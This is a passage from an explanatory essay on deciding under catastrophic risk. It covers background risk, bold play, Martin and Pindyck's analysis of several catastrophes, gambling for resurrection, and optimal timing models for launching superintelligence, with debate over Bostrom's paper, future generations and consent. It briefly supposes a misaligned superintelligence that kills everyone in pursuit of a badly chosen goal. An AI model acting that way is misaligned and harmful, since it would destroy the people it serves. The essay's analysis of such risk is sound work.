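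Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate the effect with a person who has 50 units of wealth and values extra money five times as much if she lives as if she dies. With their utility functions, she would pay about 2.5 units to cut a 1% risk of death to zero, and about 4 units to cut a 50% risk to 49%. The difference is modest because she still cares somewhat about what happens to her money after she dies. If she had a needy family, she might care much more, which could shrink the effect further or reverse it.

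The high-payment effect works in the opposite direction, because somebody who pays a lot for safety becomes poorer and finds each further dollar harder to give up. For example, a community near a toxic waste dump might pay a million dollars to remove a danger that would kill 0.1 people on average, but a typical individual facing that 10% risk alone probably wouldn't pay that much. The dead-anyway effect tends to be stronger when the starting risk is high and the reduction on offer is small.

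The effect also depends on a gap in the insurance market. The economists Friedrich Breyer and Stefan Felder point out in *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) that the usual explanation assumes people have no access to annuities or life insurance. If someone could trade the money she will have if she dies for more money if she lives, her money would no longer be worth so little to her that she would spend it freely on a small chance of survival. Pratt and Zeckhauser had themselves proved a similar result, that with complete and fair insurance of this kind, people who start with the same prospects would together pay the same for a given reduction in deaths, however the risk was spread among them. No insurer could offer such a contract against human extinction, so this objection has less force for the largest catastrophes.

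A different limit matters more when a group is choosing. Patients who expect to die will spend public money as freely as their own, but most of the people who provide it will live and have other uses for it. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore ask what everyone would agree to before learning who will be in danger. If everyone is equally wealthy, the group would agree to spend each dollar where it reduces risk the most, and not to pay more for the same reduction when someone is already close to death.

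### When the gamble leaves the danger alone

In the roulette problem, paying makes the player's one gun safer. Suppose instead that a second gun will be fired at her whatever she does about the first. The second gun is a background risk. Let *b* be the probability that it kills her, and suppose that it is independent of everything else. An option that has a probability *p* of avoiding its own catastrophe, and a good outcome worth *v*, then has an expected utility of

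(1 − *b*) × *p* × *v*

The factor (1 − *b*) is the same for every option, so it can't change their ranking. With a background risk of 50%, the expected utilities of A, B and C from the previous section fall by half, to 22.5, 26.4 and 31.5. C still ranks first, and would even if *b* were 99%.

Risk weighting gives the same answer if the risk function is a power of *p*. If the function squares *p*, background risk multiplies every score by (1 − *b*)², so B keeps its lead under that rule, with 11.6 against 11.0 for C and 10.1 for A. Some other risk functions let background risk change the ranking, but then the change comes from the person's attitude to risk, which would need a separate defence.

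A high background risk shrinks a gamble's expected benefit and its added danger by the same factor, so it doesn't by itself make the gamble more attractive. If *b* is 95%, the total chance of catastrophe is 95.5% under A and 96.5% under C. That extra percentage point looks small next to the difference between their good outcomes, 90 for C and 50 for A. But the decision-maker gets the 90 only if she also survives the background danger, so the expected gain has shrunk by a factor of 20, just as the extra risk has. Anyone who discounts the extra risk but not the benefit will find almost any gamble attractive.

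The rule of ignoring gaps of up to two percentage points can lead to the same mistake. A regulator who follows it would normally choose A over C, but with a background risk of 95% she would treat them as equally safe, even though neither option has changed.

There are two important exceptions. One is a gamble that lowers *b* itself, so that part of the danger is no longer in the background. Suppose the danger is *d* if people leave things alone and *d*′ if the gamble works, and that the gamble has its own probability *x* of ending in catastrophe. If nothing else is at stake, the gamble is worth taking when

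(1 − *x*) × (1 − *d*′) > 1 − *d*

Cutting the danger from 80% to 70% justifies an *x* of up to 33%, while cutting it from 20% to 10% justifies only up to about 11%. Both cuts are ten points, but the first raises the probability of survival by half, from 20% to 30%. The same reasoning applies in the four-bullet problem, and it is why the saying that desperate situations call for desperate measures is partly right.

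The other exception is a gamble with a benefit that arrives before the disaster. Suppose a safe option brings a benefit worth 50 in the distant future. A risky option brings the same 50, plus 10 immediately, but adds a 30% chance of losing the 50. Without background risk, the safe option has the higher expected value, 50 against 45. With a background risk of 50% in the years between, the risky option is better, 27.5 against 25, because the danger halves the expected value of the future benefit but doesn't affect the immediate 10. The risky option becomes better once the background risk, *b*, exceeds one third. For the same reason, someone with a few weeks to live may sensibly start smoking again, since the pleasure is immediate and they are unlikely to live long enough to suffer most of the harm.

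The derivation also assumes that the two dangers are independent, which isn't always true. Take a background risk of 50% again. If C failed only in cases where the background disaster would have struck anyway, C's own danger wouldn't lower its expected utility, which would be 45 instead of 31.5. If C failed only in cases that the background disaster spared, its expected utility would be 18, which is less than A's 22.5. So "we may be doomed anyway" can support a gamble that fails only when the background disaster would have happened regardless. But the person making that argument has to show that the failures overlap, and a high *b* alone doesn't show it.

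### Bold play

Sometimes a person will die unless he gambles and wins. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this situation in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Shepp (2009) retells their problem as the story of a debtor whom the mafia will kill unless he repays the whole debt. He has part of the money and access to a casino where the odds are against him.

Suppose he has 10 units, needs 20, and can bet on red at an American roulette wheel, which wins on 18 of the 38 pockets and pays even money. He could stake everything at once, or make smaller bets until he has either 20 units or none. If he makes bets of one size, and *q* is the probability of losing each one, his chance of success is

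1 / [1 + (*q*/*p*)ⁿ]

where *p* is the probability of winning a bet and *n* is the number of stakes he starts with. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the wheel were tilted in his favour by the same amount.

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching 20 when red wins 18 times in 38 | When red wins 20 times in 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
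| 1 | 25.9% | 74.1% |

At the ordinary wheel, the casino keeps an average of about 5.3% of what he stakes. If he makes one bet of 10 units, he loses about 0.53 of a unit on average. If he bets one unit at a time, he makes about 92 bets on average before he finishes and loses about 4.8 units. He ends with either 20 units or nothing, so his chance of success is his average final sum divided by 20. This is 9.47/20 with the single bet and 5.17/20 with one-unit bets. Small bets lower his chance because he stakes more in total, and the casino keeps a share of it on average.

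The gap grows as the target moves further away. If he needed 40 units, staking 10 and then 20 would succeed about 22% of the time, while one-unit bets would succeed less than 3% of the time.

Bold play means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Chen (2012) reports that Dubins and Savage proved that no other strategy gives a better chance of reaching a fixed target in this simple type of casino when the odds are unfavourable or fair. Shepp notes that other strategies can do equally well. If the casino limits the size of bets, bold play remains optimal when the limit is, say, a quarter of the target, but it may not be when the limit is between a quarter and a third, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*.

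If the odds favour the gambler, each bet adds to his money on average, so he should make as many as he can. *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* shows that betting the smallest amount permitted is then optimal, and that if he could bet as little as he liked, he could reach the target with probability 1. Even with bets of a tenth of a unit, the debtor at the tilted wheel would have a more than 99.99% chance of reaching his target.

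The debtor makes a single large bet because it gives him the lowest chance of death he can get, so bold play doesn't justify recklessly accepting extra danger for the sake of a prize. He also has to gamble. If he could keep his 10 units and live, his best strategy would be to stay out of the casino. And 19 units do him no more good than none, whereas in most real decisions a partial success is worth something.

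Where those conditions hold, the result favours one large risk over a long series of small ones. It also depends on the odds never improving. A surgeon who practises on easier cases, or an engineer who tests a part before using it, may turn unfavourable odds into favourable ones, and then a series of small risks is better than one large one.

### Several catastrophes at once

The examples so far have involved at most one danger that the decision-maker could do something about. Governments usually face several, and *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that they can make the wrong choice if they assess each danger separately.

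In the simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen unless someone prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so the two together would cut it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and in the future. Each project seems worthwhile on its own, because society would be willing to give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent one catastrophe even if the other was still going to happen.

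Martin and Pindyck measure welfare as minus the sum of 1/consumption now and 1/consumption later, so that each unit matters more to people who have less. Starting from a consumption of 1, the results are as follows:

| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −(1 + 4) | −5.00 |
| One | −(1 + 2) / 0.65 | −4.62 |
| Both | −(1 + 1) / 0.65² | −4.73 |

Preventing exactly one catastrophe is best, though preventing both is better than preventing neither. Paying for the first project leaves society poorer, and the second is then worth only about 33% of what is left, which is less than the 35% it costs.

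Picking the most valuable project first doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, society would pay up to half of its consumption to prevent the first of three catastrophes, and preventing it would cost one third. Society would pay up to three eighths to prevent each of the other two, which would cost one fifth each. If it could prevent only one, it should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better than that, but the best policy is to prevent only the second and third.

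Their general rule is that benefits add and costs multiply. Converted into units of utility, let *B* be the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and *K* the cost. Society should choose the set of projects with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

In the three-catastrophe example, the first project has *B* = 1 and *K* = 0.5, and the other two each have *B* = 0.6 and *K* = 0.25. The first project alone scores 2/1.5, or 1.33. All three together score 1.37, and the second and third together score 1.41.

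When Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to rough estimates for seven dangers, the answer depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At one plausible rate, society should prevent a major epidemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. At a higher rate, it should also prevent the climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. They stress that the inputs are speculative, so the example is more useful as evidence that the projects interact than as a guide to which ones to fund.

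Martin and Pindyck's work also seems to conflict with the (1 − *b*) derivation, because they find that other dangers make preventing a catastrophe *more* valuable. In the two-catastrophe example, society would pay 33% to prevent one of them if it were the only one, but 40% if the other remained. The results differ because people survive these catastrophes but are poorer afterwards. A second catastrophe leaves people with less to lose, which lowers the value of prevention, but it also makes each remaining unit of consumption more valuable, which raises it. The second effect is larger under the assumption they usually make about how fast extra consumption loses its value. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the two effects cancel out and society can assess each project separately.

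A catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no survivors to be poorer. Suppose there are two independent dangers, each with a 40% chance of killing everyone, and that removing either one reduces the value of surviving by 35%. Doing nothing keeps 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the original value. Removing one danger keeps 0.6 × 0.65, or 39%, and removing both keeps 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. The percentages are the same as in Martin and Pindyck's example, but now it is best to remove both. This result depends on each removal taking a share of the value of surviving. If each cost a sum of money instead, the second payment would hurt more than the first, and the value of removing one danger would again depend on whether the other was removed.

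Neither version supports the idea that facing many dangers justifies gambling. Martin and Pindyck's reason for leaving some catastrophes unprevented is that prevention uses up resources. A society that faces several survivable disasters should usually pay more to avoid each of them than if it faced only one.

### Gambling for resurrection

In politics, unlike in the cases so far, the person taking the gamble is often not the one in danger. Suppose a president is losing a war. If she makes peace, the country suffers a loss of 10 and she falls from power. If she fights on, there is a 20% chance of a victory that leaves the country no worse off than before the war and keeps her in office, and an 80% chance of a defeat in which the country loses 50 and she falls from power. The country's average loss from fighting on is 40, four times its loss from peace. But if she cares only about staying in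 office, fighting on is the better choice, because it gives her a 20% chance of doing so and peace gives her none.

Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats it as a problem of getting an agent to act in the interests of the people she represents. The problem is especially serious in foreign interventions, because a head of state is likely to know much more than the public about how the war is going. Citizens who can't tell a sensible decision to continue from a desperate one have to judge her largely by the result. If they remove leaders who lose, a leader who is already losing has nothing to fear from a worse defeat.

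Fighting on is a form of bold play for the president's career, because anything short of her one target is worthless to her and declining the bet means certain failure. But when she says "We are finished anyway," she speaks as if the country were in the same position, which is either a mistake or a deception. The claim may be true of her government but false of the people who would do the fighting.

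Owners of a failing company can have the same incentive. Suppose a firm owes 100 and has assets of 90. If it closes now, its creditors recover 90 and its owners get nothing. A bet with a 30% chance of adding 20 and a 70% chance of losing 40 would cost the firm 22 on average. The owners would still have reason to take it, because it gives them a 30% chance of ending up with 10 and they cannot end up with less than nothing. The creditors' average recovery would fall from 90 to 65.

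Giving the president and the owners something to lose would help prevent both gambles. They may already know the odds, so more accurate estimates of the danger wouldn't stop them. In the example, the president would make peace if she could then keep her freedom and pension, and if these were worth more to her than a 20% chance of staying in office. But voters may not want to promise that to someone who led them into a disastrous war, and a promise made in advance would make it less risky for her successor to start another one.

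## When is it better to wait for a safer chance?

A patient who needs a dangerous operation may do better to have it next year if surgeons are improving faster than her illness is getting worse. She therefore has to decide when to have the operation as well as whether to have it. Waiting lowers the step risk, which is the chance that the operation kills her, but adds to the state risk, which is the chance that the illness kills her first. She should wait until a little more delay would add as much risk as it removes.

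### The stopping rule

Suppose that taking the step today would end in catastrophe with probability *P*₀, and that further work shrinks this risk at a steady rate *r*, the rate of safety progress. After *T* years the remaining step risk is

*P* = *P*₀ × e^(−*rT*)

Waiting carries a state risk of *m* a year, which success would end. (Writers on timing often call *m* the background hazard.) The chance of surviving the wait is e^(−*mT*), so the chance of getting through both dangers is

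e^(−*mT*) × (1 − *P*₀ × e^(−*rT*))

Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives *r* × *P* = *m* × (1 − *P*), or

*P* = *m* / (*m* + *r*)

One more year of waiting lowers the step risk by about *r* × *P*. It also adds a risk of about *m* × (1 − *P*), because a death during the wait only matters if the step would have succeeded. As *P* falls, the reduction from another year shrinks and the added risk grows, so there is a single best time to stop waiting. If the step risk is already below *m*/(*m* + *r*), it is best to take the step now.

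Suppose launching superintelligence today would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that risk falls at 10% a year. If only the deaths of people now alive count, the yearly loss from waiting (*m*) is about 2.5%, and it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 20%, after about 9 years. At that point, waiting another year would reduce the launch risk by two percentage points (10% of 20%), but the loss from waiting would also be two points (2.5% of 80%). If only extinction counts, and its yearly risk during the wait is 0.1%, it is best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%, after about 39 years.

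| Chance of getting through | Launch now | After 9 years | After 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a person alive today (*m* = 2.5%) | 50% | 64% | 37% |
| For the species (*m* = 0.1%) | 50% | 79% | 95% |

Each policy looks terrible by the standard that favors the other. Waiting nine years carries a one-in-five chance of extinction, and more than 60% of the people now alive would die during the 39-year wait.

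The remaining risk at which to stop waiting, *m*/(*m* + *r*), doesn't depend on the starting risk. Someone who thinks a launch today would be 90% likely to fail should launch at the same remaining risk as someone who says 50%, if they agree about *m* and *r*, but she will have to wait about six years longer.

The rate of safety progress has a less obvious effect:

| Safety progress (*r*) | People alive today: launch at | Wait | Species: launch at | Wait |
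|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 50% | none | 4.8% | 118 years |
| 5% a year | 33% | 8 years | 2.0% | 65 years |
| 10% a year | 20% | 9 years | 1.0% | 39 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8% | 5 years | 0.2% | 11 years |

When the risk is falling quickly, the best wait is short because most of the reduction happens early. A short wait can also be best when the risk is falling very slowly, because waiting longer reduces it so little. For people alive today, the best wait is longest when the risk falls by about 8% a year.

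Bostrom's survey of earlier work describes a minimalist model by Binder (2021) that balances the same two dangers. In that model, the best moment comes when the chance of *success* is growing at a proportional rate equal to the yearly hazard. In the example, that chance is 80% and rising by two points a year, a proportional rate of 2.5%, which equals *m*.

The rule also shows why a threatened government might launch earlier than is best for everyone else. If it fears a 1% chance each year that war will destroy it, and cares only about its own survival, it should launch after 17 years, when launching carries a risk of about 9%. The best time for humanity as a whole would be 22 years later.

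This assumes *m* and *r* stay constant. If the yearly danger never falls, waiting for ever means certain death, so even a terrible gamble is eventually worth taking. People who expect the danger to fall, perhaps through better defences against pandemics, have a reason to wait longer than the formula implies.

### What the 97% figure means

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* starts without any waiting at all. As the first section explained, launching now beats never launching, in average years of life, if the chance that the launch kills everyone is below about 97%. The general condition is

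*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If the quality of life doubled after the launch, the cut-off would rise to 98.6%. If success brought only 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the same doubling would raise the cut-off from one third to two thirds.

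Many readers took the 97% as a risk that Bostrom would accept. One commenter on the forum version pointed to a footnote that lets *x* stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the same calculation favours a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives each survivor 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would take that deal. The commenter argued that the gamble is even worse than the deal for anyone who cares at all about future generations, since the deal's survivors could rebuild and a failed launch would leave no survivors.

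Bostrom replied that the model only shows where life expectancy breaks even, and that calling 97% "acceptable" could be highly misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that the deal would leave people with very unequal lives. His reply fairly describes what the calculation can support, but the readers' mistake is partly understandable because his own table of cut-offs is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

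He also notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, which would further raise the tolerable chance of misalignment. Another commenter replied that survival could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people controlled the system and kept everyone else in permanent servitude. A third thought this unlikely, because human servants would have no economic use once machines did everything better. If servitude lasted as long as the good outcome and was as bad as that outcome is good, each percentage point of its probability would lower the tolerable chance of extinction by two points.

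### Impatience and diminishing returns

The paper's later models drop the assumption that every year of life counts equally. At a 3% discount rate, a year counts for less the later it comes, even for someone certain to live that long. The 1,400 years then count as about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years as about 18.

Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as before. Finally, he assumes that each extra year of life adds less value than the last, using a curve from health economics in which value grows as lifespan to the power of 0.74. If we apply that curve to years alone, ignoring their quality, a person offered the first section's coin toss, which doubles her remaining life on heads and kills her on tails, would want at least a 60% chance of heads.

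The table below applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The last column adds a calculation he doesn't make, raising the probability of success to the power of 2.5. This weighting comes from Buchak's climate example and is near the limit of what she considers reasonable caution.

| Assumption added | Break-even risk | Break-even with risk weighting |
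|---|---|---|
| Plain years of life | 97% | 76% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 21% |
| Life twice as good after success | 72% | 40% |
| Diminishing value of extra life | 61% | 31% |

The discount rate makes the biggest difference, so the 97% depends mainly on the premise that a year of life many centuries from now matters as much as next year. Someone who rejects that premise and is also very cautious might refuse a 25% risk even if she cared only about her own prospects. The PDF of the paper uses the word "clear" for the claim that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The forum version uses "plausible", which fits these numbers better.

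### The best date to launch

When waiting is possible, Bostrom's simplest timing model gives a close relative of the stopping rule. The best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The only new term is *m*₁. People still die after a successful launch, though much more slowly, and they get some value from the years they live while waiting. If *m*₁ were zero, this would be exactly the stopping rule.

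Some of the waiting times from Bostrom's table, with no discounting, are as follows:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

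(The original gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year. A commenter who recalculated the table found that it should be about 31.4, and the formula in the paper's appendix confirms this.)

Some of the added assumptions lengthen the best wait and others shorten it. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3, then doubling the quality of life shortens it to 6.7, and adding diminishing value raises it to 8.4. The remaining risk at launch is then about 21%. The best wait changes much more when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting raises the best wait from none to 29 years, doubling the quality of life returns it to none, and diminishing value raises it to about four years, with a 48% risk at launch.

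It might seem that a good enough future would justify launching at once, whatever the risk. The model doesn't have that implication. If the prize is infinitely good, the years before launch stop mattering, and the only aim left is to reach the prize. The best moment is then when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ + discount rate) / (*m*₀ + discount rate + *r*)

The same stopping rule applies here, with the discount rate added to the death rate, because both reduce the value of a prize that people have to wait for. If the discount rate is 3% and the risk falls by 10% a year, it is better to wait whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good the prize is.

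Repeating the calculation each year doesn't postpone the launch for ever, as one commenter worried it would. Even if the people alive next year also have an average of 40 years left, the step risk will have fallen, so they'll get a shorter delay. In the nine-year example, people who repeat the calculation a year later find that they have about eight years to go.

Bostrom describes a more serious version of the problem, in which those who control the launch may always be people who are neither very old nor very ill and would personally gain from waiting a few more decades. After those decades, others in the same position may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could put off the launch indefinitely.

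### Moving fast, then pausing

So far the risk has fallen at the same rate throughout. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the real thing and use its abilities to help them. Later they'll have solved the easier problems and progress will slow down. In one of his scenarios, a system starts with a 50% risk and the risk falls like this:

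| Time since the system became available | Yearly fall in risk up to then | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| 1.3 years | 25% | 26% |
| 6.3 years | 5% | 20% |
| Later | 2% | falls slowly |

The risk falls by nearly half in the first 16 months, then by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five years. The best time to launch therefore tends to be at the end of one of these stages. In this scenario, the best wait is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

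If safety work goes faster once the system exists, there may be a reason to build it sooner and then pause before launching it, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and the risk falls by 10% a year until it is built and again in the third stage. Suppose also that developers could instead build it at once. If the initial risk were 20%, they should do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. At 50%, they should still build at once but pause for about four years. At 80% or more, they shouldn't speed up at all.

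This assumes that the burst of progress after the system arrives is equally large, in percentage terms, however quickly developers got there. If people understood a rushed system less well, or if the burst depended on years of preparation, hurrying would lose part of the benefit meant to justify it. The developers must also be willing to stop once they have something extremely valuable. Whether a real pause would deliver the progress is a separate question.

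The best pause also changes if life becomes safer or more dangerous while people wait. In the scenario in the table, with an initial risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If medicine had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause would be 18 years, or about 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. If the arrival of nearly superintelligent systems doubled the death rate, it would be 2.6 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely than one for the better, because new treatments take years to test and distribute, while new weapons could spread quickly.

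He concedes that the prospect of better medicine alone could justify a long delay. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then bring about as many deaths as a wait of under ten years does now. A commenter objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although much depends on it. He replied that progress against ageing would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far and that war or social collapse could still kill people in the meantime.

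### Letting tests decide

A fixed date is a poor plan if people can learn how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, the decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk and gives equal credence to seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, she runs a test. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, and she updates her credences on the result.

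These tests can expose a terrible system, but they are too weak to show that a decent one is safe. Suppose she thinks a system is equally likely to have a 20% risk or an 80% risk. If the system passes one test, her credence in the 80% risk falls from 50% to 20%. But if the two possible risks are 10% and 20%, a pass only lowers her credence in the higher one from 50% to 47%.

Tests still help, sometimes by delaying a launch and sometimes by allowing an earlier one. In one scenario, they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the decision-maker no longer holds back systems that look safe. She does about 3% better overall in both scenarios. The gain disappears if nobody is willing to postpone a launch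 after a failed test.

### Who gains from hurrying?

The 2.5% yearly death rate is an average, and the best time to launch varies a lot from person to person. Under the simple stopping rule, with a 50% initial risk and 10% safety progress, someone with ten years to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait more than twelve years. Young people have reason to wait even longer than this suggests, because most of their risk of death comes late in life. A healthy 20-year-old has a yearly risk of death of only about 0.07%, so she loses little by waiting, provided that the launch comes before she is old.

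Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence and less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour a shorter wait. It would favour a longer wait if people have had a full life by about seventy and gain little from living longer, since the young would then lose far more than the old from a failed launch. Bostrom doubts that view and thinks people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

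### When the prize is wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the AI makes everyone 7% richer each year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing them all. Being alive at today's income is worth 5 units, on a scale where a 1% rise in income is now worth 0.01. The first year of growth therefore adds 0.07 and costs 1% of 5, or 0.05, so it is worth running the AI for at least a while. When to stop depends on what happens as people get richer:

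| Value of being alive at income *c* (today = 1) | Best running time | Final income | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + log *c* | 29 years | 7.4 times today's | 25% |
| 5 + (1 − 1/*c*) | 4 years | 1.3 times today's | 4% |

The two formulas give the same value today to being alive and to a small pay rise. Under the first, a further 7% rise in income always adds the same value, so the planner continues until life is so good that even a 1% chance of losing it outweighs the benefit of more growth. Under the second, no income could raise the value of being alive above 6, so further growth soon adds little, while a catastrophe would still take away almost as much as before.

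Jones also finds that people should tolerate a far larger total risk if the AI lowers death rates as well. There is a limit to how much a person can benefit from being richer this year, but an extra year of life gives her another year in which to enjoy an ordinary income. This explains how growth models can recommend great caution while Bostrom's models tolerate high risks. The gain in his models is mostly extra years of life, and in most of his calculations the value of those years falls slowly or not at all.

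### What about future generations?

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it ignores everyone who hasn't been born. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, and that it's useful to work out what each part implies. His earlier papers took the opposite approach and gave priority to preventing extinction.

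The best wait is much longer for people who are only partly selfish. Another commenter rebuilt the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely selfish person does best to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Accepting 1,008 years instead allows a wait of 11 years, which by the model's formula lowers the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

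In the model, everyone has the same yearly risk of dying, so about a quarter of the people now alive would die during those 11 years, compared with less than 2% during the eight months. But even a modest concern for the future overturns the advice to launch almost at once. Bostrom's results depend much more on who counts than on the discount rate or the quality of life.

On another view, human extinction would not deprive the far future of its value, because the AI systems that replaced people could have lives at least as good as theirs. Häggström calls those who favour such a replacement "AI successionists", and notes that Bostrom does not argue as one of them. Even if this view is right, it justifies less hurry than one might expect. Suppose nine in ten failed launches would leave a civilisation of AIs as valuable as a human one. An initial 50% risk of failure would then carry only a 5%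 risk of losing the far future's value. The best time to launch is still when this smaller risk has fallen to 1%, which takes about 16 years instead of 39.

That calculation already relies on assumptions that favor the successionists. Nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences, and a system that kills everyone in pursuit of a badly chosen goal may fill the future with something worthless. Even a good future for the successors wouldn't benefit the people killed, so on a person-affecting view their deaths count in full.

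### What do people actually want?

A person-affecting view could count everything that existing people care about, but Bostrom mainly counts the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that people also care about their children's happiness, the world's survival, and living in a world they understand. He thought the surgery comparison left out the patient's preferences.

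Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He added that AI could help people understand the world, much of which already baffles them. He accepted that wanting humanity to survive matters, but said it belonged in the analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside. This is a significant concession, because if many living people want humanity to continue, their wish belongs in a calculation about living people, and it could lengthen the wait just as the 10% sacrifice did.

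People disagree about how strong the wish is. Häggström imagines asking ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to find the idea absurd rather than accept even a 1% risk, though this is a guess and not a survey result. In contrast, a commenter on the forum version cited falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that people care mostly about those already alive. He also quoted a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way.

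A better test would separate the end of humanity from the deaths of existing people. One commenter suggested asking politicians to imagine that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life, and he was confident that they would call this a catastrophe. If he is right, they care about something that average life expectancy doesn't measure, but we still wouldn't know how many years of their own lives they would give up for it.

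### Who has to agree?

Even a correct calculation of people's interests wouldn't settle who may act on it. Häggström complains that Bostrom writes nothing about consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

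Bostrom replies to Kulveit that an analysis of the risks is useful whoever ought to decide about AI, just as it is useful to a patient who makes the final decision about her own surgery. He also expects that the actual decision process won't be ideally legitimate. His reply explains why someone might analyze the risks without discussing consent, but not why a company could go ahead without consent.

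Majority consent is a weaker standard than the rule in medicine, where most patients in a ward can't authorize surgery on the others. A launch exposes everyone or no one, so either some people face a risk they rejected or others miss a treatment they wanted. A defender of an early launch can add that nobody asked the dying to consent to the delay.

Commenters on the forum version disagreed about whether the two impositions are equally serious. One said that slower medical progress is a forgone benefit, not a harm. He argued that a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure hasn't wronged the patients, whereas a factory that gave them cancer has. Another replied that a government that forbids the research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating, which clearly harms the patient.

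The gunman comparison works only if the operation endangers nobody else. Suppose a dying man wants an operation that has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone in the hospital. The other patients may stop it, even though he will then die without having agreed to that, because his right to risk his own life doesn't extend to theirs. They would have a reason to let him go ahead if most of them had the same illness and wanted the same operation, which is roughly how Bostrom sees the world's population. His view therefore depends on what people want, and the way to find that out is to ask them.

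Asking them would still leave out young children and people not yet born. Consent also has to be informed, which is hard to arrange for something nobody has tried.

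## How well can the chance of catastrophe be known?

The timing calculations above started from an assumed risk, such as 20% or 50%. With a revolver, anyone can find the risk by counting the rounds and check it by spinning an identical cylinder a few thousand times. Neither method works for an event that has never happened and might leave nobody to record the result. People can only offer credences, which may rest on anything from well-tested physics to a hunch.

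### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

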